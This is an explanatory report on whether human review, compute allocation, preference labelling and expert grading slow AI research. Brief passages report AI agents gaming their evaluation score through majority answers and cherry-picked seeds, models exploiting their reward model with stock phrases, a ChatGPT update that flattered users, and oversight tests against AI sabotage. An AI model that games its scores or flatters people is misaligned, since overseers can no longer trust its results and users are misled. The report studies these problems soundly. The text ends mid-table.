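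Adding more AI reviewers may not help much if they all notice the same things. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested this on scientific papers from the Nature family of journals, with 45 scientists judging the reviews. Three human reviewers together raised 11.5 distinct issues per paper, while three AI reviewers raised 3.1 because they repeated one another much more. Mixed panels did far better than all-AI panels at making points that earned fully positive ratings and that no other reviewer had made. Three people produced 3.9 of these points per paper, as did two people with one AI. One person with two AIs produced 3.5, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and three AIs produced 1.8.

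If this carried over to code, one person with two AI reviewers could do nearly as well as a panel of three people, so the same staff could review three times as much work. That would fall well short of the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. Code is easier to check than a scientific paper in one respect, because a reviewer can run it to see whether it works. The finding about overlap is still a reason for concern when one Claude model reviews code that another wrote.

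### When review lowers quality

Human review can lower the quality of work as well as take time. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a randomised trial at Yale with more than 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared after human review because reviewers often edited that work back towards average. Fuqua's newsletter is a second-hand account, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

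*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that people who revised abstracts made about 300 edits per session without improving the final quality. Their edits helped most in weak passages and brought diminishing returns in stronger ones, which suggests that as drafts improve, editors have less to add and more chances to make a good passage worse. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a related problem in a study of radiologists, who did no better with a highly capable AI tool. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that it often relied on the same information they had.

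A reviewer whose edits make the work worse limits progress even if the review takes no time. In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, such a reviewer would reduce the fraction of each gain that reaches the next system, while a queue for review would lengthen the delay. This problem is probably less common in code review than in writing or diagnosis, because code reviewers usually accept a change or send it back instead of rewriting it, and automatic tests can expose a bad edit. The risk looks greater when a person revises an agent's research plan or its interpretation of an experiment.

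### Measuring whether review slows work or thins out

Review delayed work at the software firm during 2025, and the firm then reduced the delay by reviewing less closely. The AI companies may have done the same, but their published figures are not enough to confirm it. Bodkin and colleagues note that no leading AI company has published measures of how well people understand what its agents produce.

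Average time to merge is a poor guide to whether human review is the bottleneck, because it also falls when a company skips reviews. A company would need to report waiting times separately for changes that got a close human reading, an approval without comment, and automated review only. It would also need to record how many minutes reviewers spend per hundred lines and how often other work was waiting for the change. Review is holding work back if the minutes hold steady while the queue grows, but if the minutes fall and the queue stays short, people are checking less.

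None of these figures would show whether the lost attention matters, but a company could test this by planting ordinary bugs and counting how many survive each kind of review. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues, for companies to test whether their oversight would catch an AI system that someone had instructed to sabotage experiments. If approvals without comment catch no more planted bugs than automated review alone, the approver adds little except delay.

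The cleanest test would be to randomly assign low-risk changes to a human reviewer or to automated review alone, then compare how long they take and how often they cause problems. If 1% of changes cause a serious problem after human review, the software firm would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. It handled about 7,000 pull requests a month on average, so it could finish the test in under a month. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, each group would need about 23,000 changes, and the test would take nearly seven months of the firm's entire output.

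## Do decisions about priorities and compute hold research up?

Code review happens after someone has chosen what to work on. Managers make that choice when they decide which projects get computing power (compute), which small-scale results deserve a larger test, and when a big training run starts or stops. When agents can carry out any experiment on request, managers still have to make these decisions, and they have more proposals to consider.

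### How managers hand out compute

In the interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company keeps its high-level research plan stable and uses compute allocation to check regularly whether its chips and people are working on the right things. Each research division has three to five bets tied to the plan, and these get large blocks of compute. Managers also get a flexible pool that they can hand out as they like. The interviewer had heard that Chen goes through about 300 projects every one or two months, a figure Chen neither confirmed nor corrected. In 2024 OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

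If a large proposal arrives at a random time and has to wait for the next review, the average wait is half the interval between reviews. That is about six weeks with quarterly reviews and two weeks to a month with the shorter cycle. A manager with a flexible pool could fund a small idea the same day.

Review time also grows with the number of proposals. At ten minutes each, 300 proposals take 50 hours to review. If agents helped researchers propose ten times as many, review would take 500 hours, so senior managers would have to delegate more of the choices or turn down most proposals almost unread.

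Decisions about compute can hold back one line of research while others continue. OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got that share and received far less through the regular budget. The shortfall slowed the team's research, but the chips presumably went to other projects.

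A slow change of direction can lose more time. Chen gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI already had a recipe that worked, and people there asked why they should do anything else. It took a few convinced leaders and a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the idea. Even if every chip is busy during such an argument, the company loses time if the new direction turns out to be better.

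### The decision and the run

A decision holds research up most when the work waiting for it is short. The table compares a one-day decision with runs of different lengths. Its last column shows how long it would take to test 700 ideas one after another with no decisions in between.

| Length of each run | Share of the cycle taken by a one-day decision | Time to test 700 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99.7% | 2.4 days |
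| 2 hours | 92% | 58 days |
| 1 week | 12.5% | 13 years |
| 3 months | 1% | 175 years |

Waiting for people to choose slows short experiments enormously, but a company can run all of them and keep what works. A day or even a week of deliberation adds little to a three-month run. The choice of which idea to test still matters a great deal, because nobody can test all 700 ideas in three-month runs, and a company can't run several at once if each needs most of its chips.

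Suppose it takes a month on the largest cluster to test an idea at full scale, and one idea in three works. Managers who pick at random get a success every three months on average. Managers whose picks work half the time get one every two months. But if they spend two weeks on each pick while the cluster sits idle, their average goes back up to three months, the same as picking at random. If they deliberate while the previous run is still going, the average stays at two months, but they can do that only when the next choice doesn't depend on that run's result.

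Chips rarely need to sit idle, since researchers usually have something else to run. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time, after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that compute, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

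People can therefore redirect a large block of chips within days. But a restriction or a slow decision still sends chips to work that researchers would otherwise have ranked lower. It can also delay a particular run, as when OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that month for safety reasons.

All this assumes that compute is scarce, and people at the AI companies say it is. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, OpenAI's president said there won't be enough in the world "to satisfy all the demand". The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so the record can't be credited to agents alone. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

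### When a score can make the decision

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, handed a series of small decisions to a coding agent. According to Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, he gave the agent 630 lines of code for training a small language model, along with written instructions on what to try, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent changed the code, trained the model briefly and checked a single number, which measured how well the model predicted text it had not seen. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* explains that the agent kept the change if the number improved and otherwise undid it.

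Each training run lasted five minutes. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the agent improved the metric by 2.82% in one session of 10.5 hours. In a two-day run, it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes worth keeping. Together, those changes cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, even though Karpathy had already spent months tuning the code by hand.

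If Karpathy had approved each of the 700 changes himself, at two minutes apiece and only during working hours, the two days would have become about nine working days. Each experiment started from the verdict on the previous one, so the agent would have been idle while it waited for him. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes his conclusion that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck".

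Some critics replied that AI companies have used automatic search to tune models for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. If the critics are right, companies already did not have to wait for people to make choices that a score could settle, and agents have widened the range of such choices.

Karpathy argues that agents can optimise any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has an efficient stand-in such as a test on a smaller model. Companies could test the best ideas at larger and larger scales, with people contributing "optionally" at the edges. But he says agents do worse in areas that feel "softer", where results are harder to measure.

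Anthropic's agents also had a score to work towards. They closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model, while two researchers closed 23%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better, and the student learned without seeing any correct answers. The two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods, while nine agents worked a combined 800 hours over five days.

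The comparison favours the agents somewhat. They probably worked several times as many hours as the two people, could invent new methods instead of tuning old ones, and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues also chose models small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Even so, the agents needed no human decisions between experiments, and at about $22 an hour they cost far less than researchers.

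The experiment gives mixed evidence on the value of human judgement. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so researchers who allotted effort by their own hunches would have missed some good ideas. In early tests, imposing detailed workflows on the agents often made them worse. But a small amount of human direction before the run improved days of automated work. Agents that were each given a different research direction at the start improved faster and ended higher than agents left to choose for themselves, which soon crowded into a few popular approaches.

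The scores were also less reliable than they looked. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without solving the research problem. They also cherry-picked random starting points that happened to score well. Limiting answer submissions stopped these tricks only when Wen and colleagues allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

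Moving to a larger scale was harder still. One of the agents' better ideas had closed 78% of the gap in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect their implementation was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgement. Even so, a manager who had committed a large run because of the small experiment's score would have wasted it. Karpathy's changes did carry over to a larger model, but that model was also small.

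Deciding what to scale up remains difficult to automate, even when agents can use a score to guide small experiments. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in AI safety research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them.

### Choices without a score

Managers usually have no score for choosing between research directions. At OpenAI, people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Very little of the text its agents produce is high-level planning, but this may understate their influence on decisions, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

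Anthropic has tried to measure how well its models make smaller research choices. It examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 sessions, it found a moment where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the researcher or the tested model had proposed the better step.

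Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the person had gone astray, which makes the human choice easy to beat. When it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment fell into one of these two groups, a model with these success rates would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers went astray more than two-thirds of the time.

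A model could still be useful as a second opinion. If researchers went wrong at one moment in five, the model would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time. But they would benefit only if someone could tell which suggestions were better, which is the judgement the test was meant to measure.

The test has weaknesses that larger samples would not fix. The judge knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's suggestion, which nobody carried out. The judge was also a Claude model and might favour ideas like its own. Anthropic ran the second set of moments partly to check for this, and the low success rate there suggests that the judge did not simply favour Claude's ideas. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is very different from deciding what a team should work on next quarter. Anthropic reports large gaps between its models and skilled people in choosing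 goals.

### What researchers say limits them

In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, when AI agents could do little research planning or execution. The interviewees said high-level planning takes relatively little time but is crucial to a project's productivity, and is one of the hardest parts of research to automate. Their views on allocating compute were less clear. All eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on writing and debugging code rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results.

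Two of them were far more optimistic than the rest, predicting that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a written description. OpenAI claims to have achieved much of this in two years, at least for well-defined tasks, so even these two may have been too cautious about how soon agents could run experiments. Their doubts about automating high-level choices have been more accurate so far.

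Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers similar questions in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven named compute as a limit and five named data. Ten described a trade-off between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. One researcher at a leading AI company called human time "a very key constraint on progress", but expected this constraint to disappear once models could reliably evaluate their own answers.

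Fifteen of the 25 distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot the valuable ones. If that is right, managers who decide faster would help less than managers who judge ideas better, and models trained on past research might learn to favour typical ideas over exceptional ones.

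These answers deserve some caution. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who agreed to talk may hold stronger views than the rest. Only seven worked at leading AI companies at the time, and the interviews took place before the large rise in agent use in 2026. The answers are still useful evidence that researchers worried about compute more often than about data, and that several expected human judgement to matter after execution became easy.

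### Faster research under human direction

Anthropic argues that progress could speed up greatly even if its models never acquire good research judgement. It says most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the field come years apart. People could set the direction while agents did the rest. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is consistent with this, since the company's staff attribute the speedup mainly to AI assisting people.

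Many researchers seem able to direct more agents than they do now. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. The gap suggests that many researchers are below the limit of what one person can direct, though heavy spending doesn't prove good research and some jobs suit agents better than others.

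How much this speeds up research depends on how much compute each project needs. If setting direction takes 5% of a researcher's time and agents do the rest, she could direct 20 times as many projects. With the same chips, each project would get a twentieth of the compute. That is enough if the projects are five-minute tests like Karpathy's, or if agents find ways to get the same answer from a smaller run. If each idea needs weeks on most of the cluster, the other 19 have to wait, and she mainly contributes by choosing the right one to run first.

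## Can AI feedback replace human preference labels, and how much time does it save?

Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes without him because it could check each one against a single number. A company that wants its model to give kinder advice or clearer explanations has no such number, so it makes one from people's choices. Labellers compare pairs of answers, and the company trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer. Collecting the choices takes weeks, and the company has to repeat much of the work each time its model changes. Another AI model can produce as many labels in hours.

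### How training on human preferences works

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already answer questions reasonably well and repeats five steps:

1. The company gives the model a prompt and samples two answers, often from two slightly different versions of the model.
2. A person reads both answers and records which is better.
3. The company uses thousands of these preference labels to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
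4. It trains the original model with reinforcement learning, so that answers with higher scores become more likely.
5. It samples new pairs from the improved model and collects labels again.

The third step uses a pairwise loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c and y_r are the answers the labeller chose and rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability that a person would choose y_c. If both answers get the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training changes the reward model most where its scores contradict the labeller's choice.

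The reward model can then score millions of answers without anyone reading them, so people delay the fifth step rather than the fourth. Meta explained why in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on an openly released chat model. As the chat model improves, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores quickly become unreliable. Labels for the third round have to compare answers from the second-round model, so people can't start making them until the second round of training ends.

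### Where the weeks go

Much of the delay in getting human preference labels comes before the first useful label. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract worth about $500,000, under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks and the first weeks go to calibration. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert adds that buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they narrow down what they want. He commissioned such data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

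Meta's labelling for Llama 2 is an example of a large programme from 2023. Labellers wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta received 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, or about 101,000 a week. If each comparison took five minutes, that would be about 8,400 hours of labelling a week, or full-time work for about 210 people. Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model as the batches came in, roughly one every three weeks if it spaced them evenly.

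Later batches were harder to label because the model had improved, and labellers often had to choose between two good answers. Labels on close pairs are also less useful. Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the human choice 81% of the time when labellers had called one answer significantly better. When they had called the difference negligible or were unsure, it was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A company with a better model therefore needs more labels, or labellers with more expertise, to learn as much.

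A year later, Meta's staff were still collecting new preference labels in every cycle of post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They also checked the quality of the labels and sent feedback to the labellers.

### Early experiments with AI labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a chat model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels on harm. They wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical and polite person would give, and a model applied them in two stages.

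In the first stage, Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful answers, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time according to a randomly chosen principle. It did this for 182,831 prompts, of which people had written about 42,000 and a model the rest. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

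In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model received the conversation, one of the principles and both answers as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it gave to the two options became the label, so a label could be 70/30 instead of a single pick. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 of these AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, then continued as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both.

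One stated aim was to shorten each iteration by removing the need for new human labels whenever the objective changed. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers simply to pick the more harmless answer, and they often rewarded refusals to discuss a topic. By late 2022 Anthropic wanted the model to explain its objections instead, but the old labels favoured evasion. People would have had to repeat tens of thousands of comparisons under new instructions. With AI labels, a researcher could edit a principle and rerun the feedback model.

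Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) then compared the two kinds of label directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained the same small model twice, once on existing human labels and once on labels from a larger model. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and holding harmless ones. People judged the results against a baseline model that had learned only from example answers.

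| People's verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless (baseline: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two trained models, they split about evenly on summaries and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. For the human figure, they assumed a crowdworker reading about 300 words and left out the cost of training labellers.

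Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. A general-purpose model scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there were no labels to collect and no reward model to go out of date. People preferred this version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, a slightly higher rate than the other methods achieved. If that result holds for larger models, the fifth step is no longer needed.

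The experiment still depended on people. Lee and colleagues chose the AI labeller's instructions by checking its answers against several thousand human labels per task, and they used about 18,000 human ratings to judge the finished models. Both experiments are now old and used far weaker models than today's. Later work mostly supports their main finding but keeps some human input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the AI labellers worked from almost the same written guidelines as the human ones, along with up to eight examples from a trusted set of labelled comparisons.

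### Rewards without preference labels

For some tasks, nobody needs to compare answers because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. Training on these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025, showed that this method can greatly improve reasoning, as *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) notes. Once people have written the problems and tests, training doesn't have to wait for them again, at least until the model can solve all the problems.

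Programs can also produce preference labels. Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. A program samples one answer with the lowercase instruction and one without it, checks which answer is in lowercase, and records that one as preferred.

*ARES* (2026) points out that verifiable rewards work only where a reliable check exists, and that they often give little guidance. No program can check whether a medical explanation is careful or a legal memo is persuasive. Where an answer can be checked, a wrong result doesn't show which step went wrong.

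Rubrics extend the approach to such tasks. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and an automated grader, which is another model, decides whether an answer meets each one. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the reward is the share of criteria the answer passes:

reward = (criteria passed) / (criteria in the rubric)

If a legal memo meets six of eight criteria, it earns 0.75. Many systems give more important criteria more weight.

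The human work is in writing the criteria. In *Autorubric* (2026), a training experiment used 402 prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each, or about 3,000 in all. The automated grader cost about $12 for the whole run. If an expert needed ten minutes to write and check each criterion, the rubrics would take about 500 hours, or about $50,000 at $100 an hour. A company could reuse the rubrics in every later run, while preference labels go out of date as the model changes.

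Models can write rubrics too. *Rubricon* (2026) trained a small model on machine-written rubrics for health questions and tested it on 500 new questions using rubrics written by experts. It scored higher at every checkpoint than the same model trained on rubrics from a rival automatic method. The experiment did not include a model trained on the experts' rubrics, so it does not show how much a company would lose by dropping the experts. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which tests a way to improve rubrics before training starts, notes that all such methods depend on the quality of the criteria.

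| Source of the reward | Human work before training | Human work in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference labels | Guidelines, recruiting, trial batches | Labelling new pairs |
| AI preference labels | Principles, a human-labelled test sample | Checking a sample of labels |
| Verifiable rewards | Problems and tests | None, until the problems become too easy |
| Rubrics and an automated grader | Criteria for each task | Checking the grader, revising criteria |

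Published reports show that human labels, verifiable rewards or both have gone into well-known models, but they don't show how much OpenAI or Anthropic use each in 2026. Lambert calls preference data the most opaque part of post-training and says few open models are released with their human preference data. The best examples he knows are the HelpSteer datasets behind Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models.

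### What AI companies now buy from people

Spending on human contractors offers some indirect evidence of whether AI feedback can replace their work. Mercor hires professionals as contractors to help train and evaluate AI models. It paid them more than $1.5 million a day in February, according to Business Insider reporting relayed in Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, and paid up to $100 an hour. That works out at about $50 per contractor per day, so most were probably working part-time or between projects.

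According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, The Information saw a financial document showing that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be over $2.2 million a day.

AI companies still buy human work despite cheap AI labels. They used to buy large volumes of simple labels, but now they want specialists in areas such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated software settings where a model learns by completing tasks. Some researchers expect these environments to replace human feedback in certain areas. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has written that people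 will teach agents to do a task once so that the agents can do it a million times.

This fits a move from labelling outputs to writing tasks and criteria, though Mercor's experts still evaluate model answers. Mercor's rapid growth also doesn't show whether total spending on people is rising, since it may have taken business from older labelling companies. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, but he has an interest in that outcome. His company relies heavily on models, and PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that it spends three times as much on running them as on employee salaries.

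### 50,000 comparisons, by people and by a model

Suppose a company wants 50,000 new comparisons for each round of training, and assume the following:

- A labeller takes five minutes per comparison, and a second person repeats one comparison in ten as a check. The company has 100 labellers, each doing six productive hours a day.
- An AI labeller reads every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and takes ten seconds each time. The company runs 200 copies at once.
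- People check 500 of the AI labels in each round.
- Training and testing the improved model takes three working days with either kind of label.

The human labelling comes to about 4,600 hours, or eight working days. The AI labelling takes about 83 minutes.

| Working days | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Writing guidelines | 5 | 5 |
| Contracting, recruiting and training labellers | 10 | 0 |
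| Trial batch, or testing the AI labeller against human labels | 5 | 5 |
| **One-time set-up** | **20** | **10** |
| Labelling | 8 | Under 2 hours |
| Checking quality | 2 | 1 |
| Training and testing the improved model | 3 | 3 |
| **Each round** | **13** | **4** |
| **Set-up and five rounds** | **85** | **30** |

AI labels save 55 working days, or 11 weeks, over five rounds, with 10 days coming from the one-time set-up and 45 from the repeated delay. For a single round, they would save 19 days. They would also cost much less, since 50,000 AI labels cost $3,000 at Lee's price of $0.06 each, while 4,600 hours of professional time at $100 an hour cost about $460,000.

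The comparison depends heavily on how many trained labellers the company can use. Labellers can work in parallel, so 1,000 of them could label a round in a day for the same number of paid hours. Each round would then take six days in total, and the whole programme 50 days. A firm with tens of thousands of contractors could supply that many if it kept enough of them trained on the company's guidelines. Half of the remaining 20-day gap would come from set-up, and the other half from labelling and quality checks.

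The speedup also depends on training time. If training took 15 days a round, each round would take 25 days with human labels and 16 with AI labels, so the switch would make a round about 1.6 times faster instead of 3.3. If agents and better hardware cut training and testing to a third of a day, a round would take more than ten days with human labels and under a day and a half with AI labels. Most of that shorter round would be the day people spend checking 500 AI labels.

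The delay also recurs whenever the company changes what it wants. The human labellers' guidelines and the AI labeller's instructions both need rewriting, but the humans also need retraining, and their old labels may be useless. The AI labeller can redo all 50,000 labels in an afternoon.

### Can a model stand in for people's judgement?

Lee and colleagues warn that an AI labeller may pass on its biases to the model it trains, and that training may amplify them. They measured one such bias, in which the labeller responds to a summary's position instead of its content. When they swapped the order of two summaries, their smallest labeller picked the same position both times in 56% of cases, and their largest did so in 18%. Averaging the labels from both orders reduces this bias, so the worked example has the AI labeller read every pair twice.

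A company can correct a bias like this only if it knows about it. Lee's best labeller agreed with human choices on summaries 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another (73–77%). But similar agreement rates don't mean that models and people make the same kinds of error. Different people's mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels, while a model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *TaP* (2025), people labelling 300 samples agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. *TaP* treats this as a sign of reliability, but it could also mean that the models share the same blind spots, as the AI reviewers of scientific papers seemed to.

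Human labels have biases too. Human and AI judges both seem to prefer longer summaries. In Lee's experiment, the model trained on human labels wrote summaries averaging 161 characters, the one trained on AI labels averaged 164, and the baseline averaged 132. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, the win rate over the baseline fell from 73% to 61% for the model trained on human labels and from 71% to 59% for the one trained on AI labels.

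One compromise is to collect many cheap AI labels and correct them with a small set of careful human ones. The statistical survey describes proofs of when such a mixture can recover people's true preferences. Lee and colleagues found no gain from a simple mixture, though they used about as much AI feedback as human feedback and suggested that a different balance might work better. They also argue that trained experts should remain the standard in areas such as medicine and law.

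Training can also teach a model to exploit weaknesses in its judge. When Bai and colleagues trained too long against their reward model, the chat model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction seemed to improve the answers. Human labels don't prevent this, because RLHF also trains against a reward model rather than directly against people. Fresh human labels can catch it, though, since a labeller who sees the same phrase in every answer can mark it down in the next round. An AI labeller might not, especially if it closely resembles the model in training.

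A grader's accuracy on past labels is a poor predictor of how well training will turn out. Lee and colleagues compared two sets of instructions for their AI labeller. The reward model trained with the first set predicted human choices more accurately, at 78% against 74%, but people preferred the final model from the second set 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues concluded that the best way to test instructions is to train the model and have people judge the result. Moving human judgement from the beginning of training to the end requires far fewer labels, but it can still delay a release.

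Regularly checking a small sample of labels would catch some problems earlier. With 500 human-checked labels, a company could measure agreement to within about four percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 78% to 70%. A small random sample could easily miss a rare fault, though.

The hardest thing to check is whether the labels still reflect what people want. Lambert argues that preferences change over time and depend on how a question is framed, so a single score can't fully capture them. He also notes that outsiders can't tell whether a finished model matches the instructions its labellers received. More human input doesn't necessarily solve this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update, trained partly on users' ratings, that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

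## Does expert grading limit how fast new capabilities can be measured?

A developer that trains a model on AI feedback still has to find out what the finished model can do. For years an answer key was often enough, because a program could check a model's answers against it and produce a score within minutes. But once models get nearly every question right, a test can't separate a good model from a better one. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

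Much of the work that companies want from models has no answer key. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in a workplace may disagree about whether a finished task is any good. The scoring method also affects the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

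When a test has no answer key, experts have to write grading criteria, do the tasks themselves to set a standard, or grade the results. They do the first two once per test, so that work delays only the test's first use. If they also grade the results, they have to do it again for every new model.

### Three tests and the expert hours behind them

OpenAI published three such tests in 2025. It built one of them, HealthBench, with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, with physician-written rubrics for judging a model's replies. If each conversation took an hour of a physician's time, the whole set took 5,000 hours, or about 19 hours per physician. An automated grader can then apply the rubrics to any number of new models without a physician. The leading models' average scores doubled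 within a year, but their performance dropped by a third in the worst case, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch by writing code that reproduced each paper's results when run on a fresh machine. The rubric for each paper is a tree with narrow pass/fail requirements at the bottom. Scores at each higher level are weighted averages of those below, up to a single overall score. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's original authors.

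Grading a single attempt by hand could take an expert tens of hours, and Starace and colleagues ran 646 attempts. At 20 hours each, hand grading would have taken one person about 13,000 hours, or nearly seven years of full-time work, so they built an automated judge.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a person. In the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and 109 minutes to assess a model's version the first time they graded that task.

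Each model attempted each public task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 to 3,600 hours of grading if a comparison takes 60 to 109 minutes. Experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as good as or better than the human version.

| Test | Expert work done once | Expert work for each new model |
|---|---|---|
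| HealthBench | Rubrics for 5,000 conversations | None, with an automated grader |
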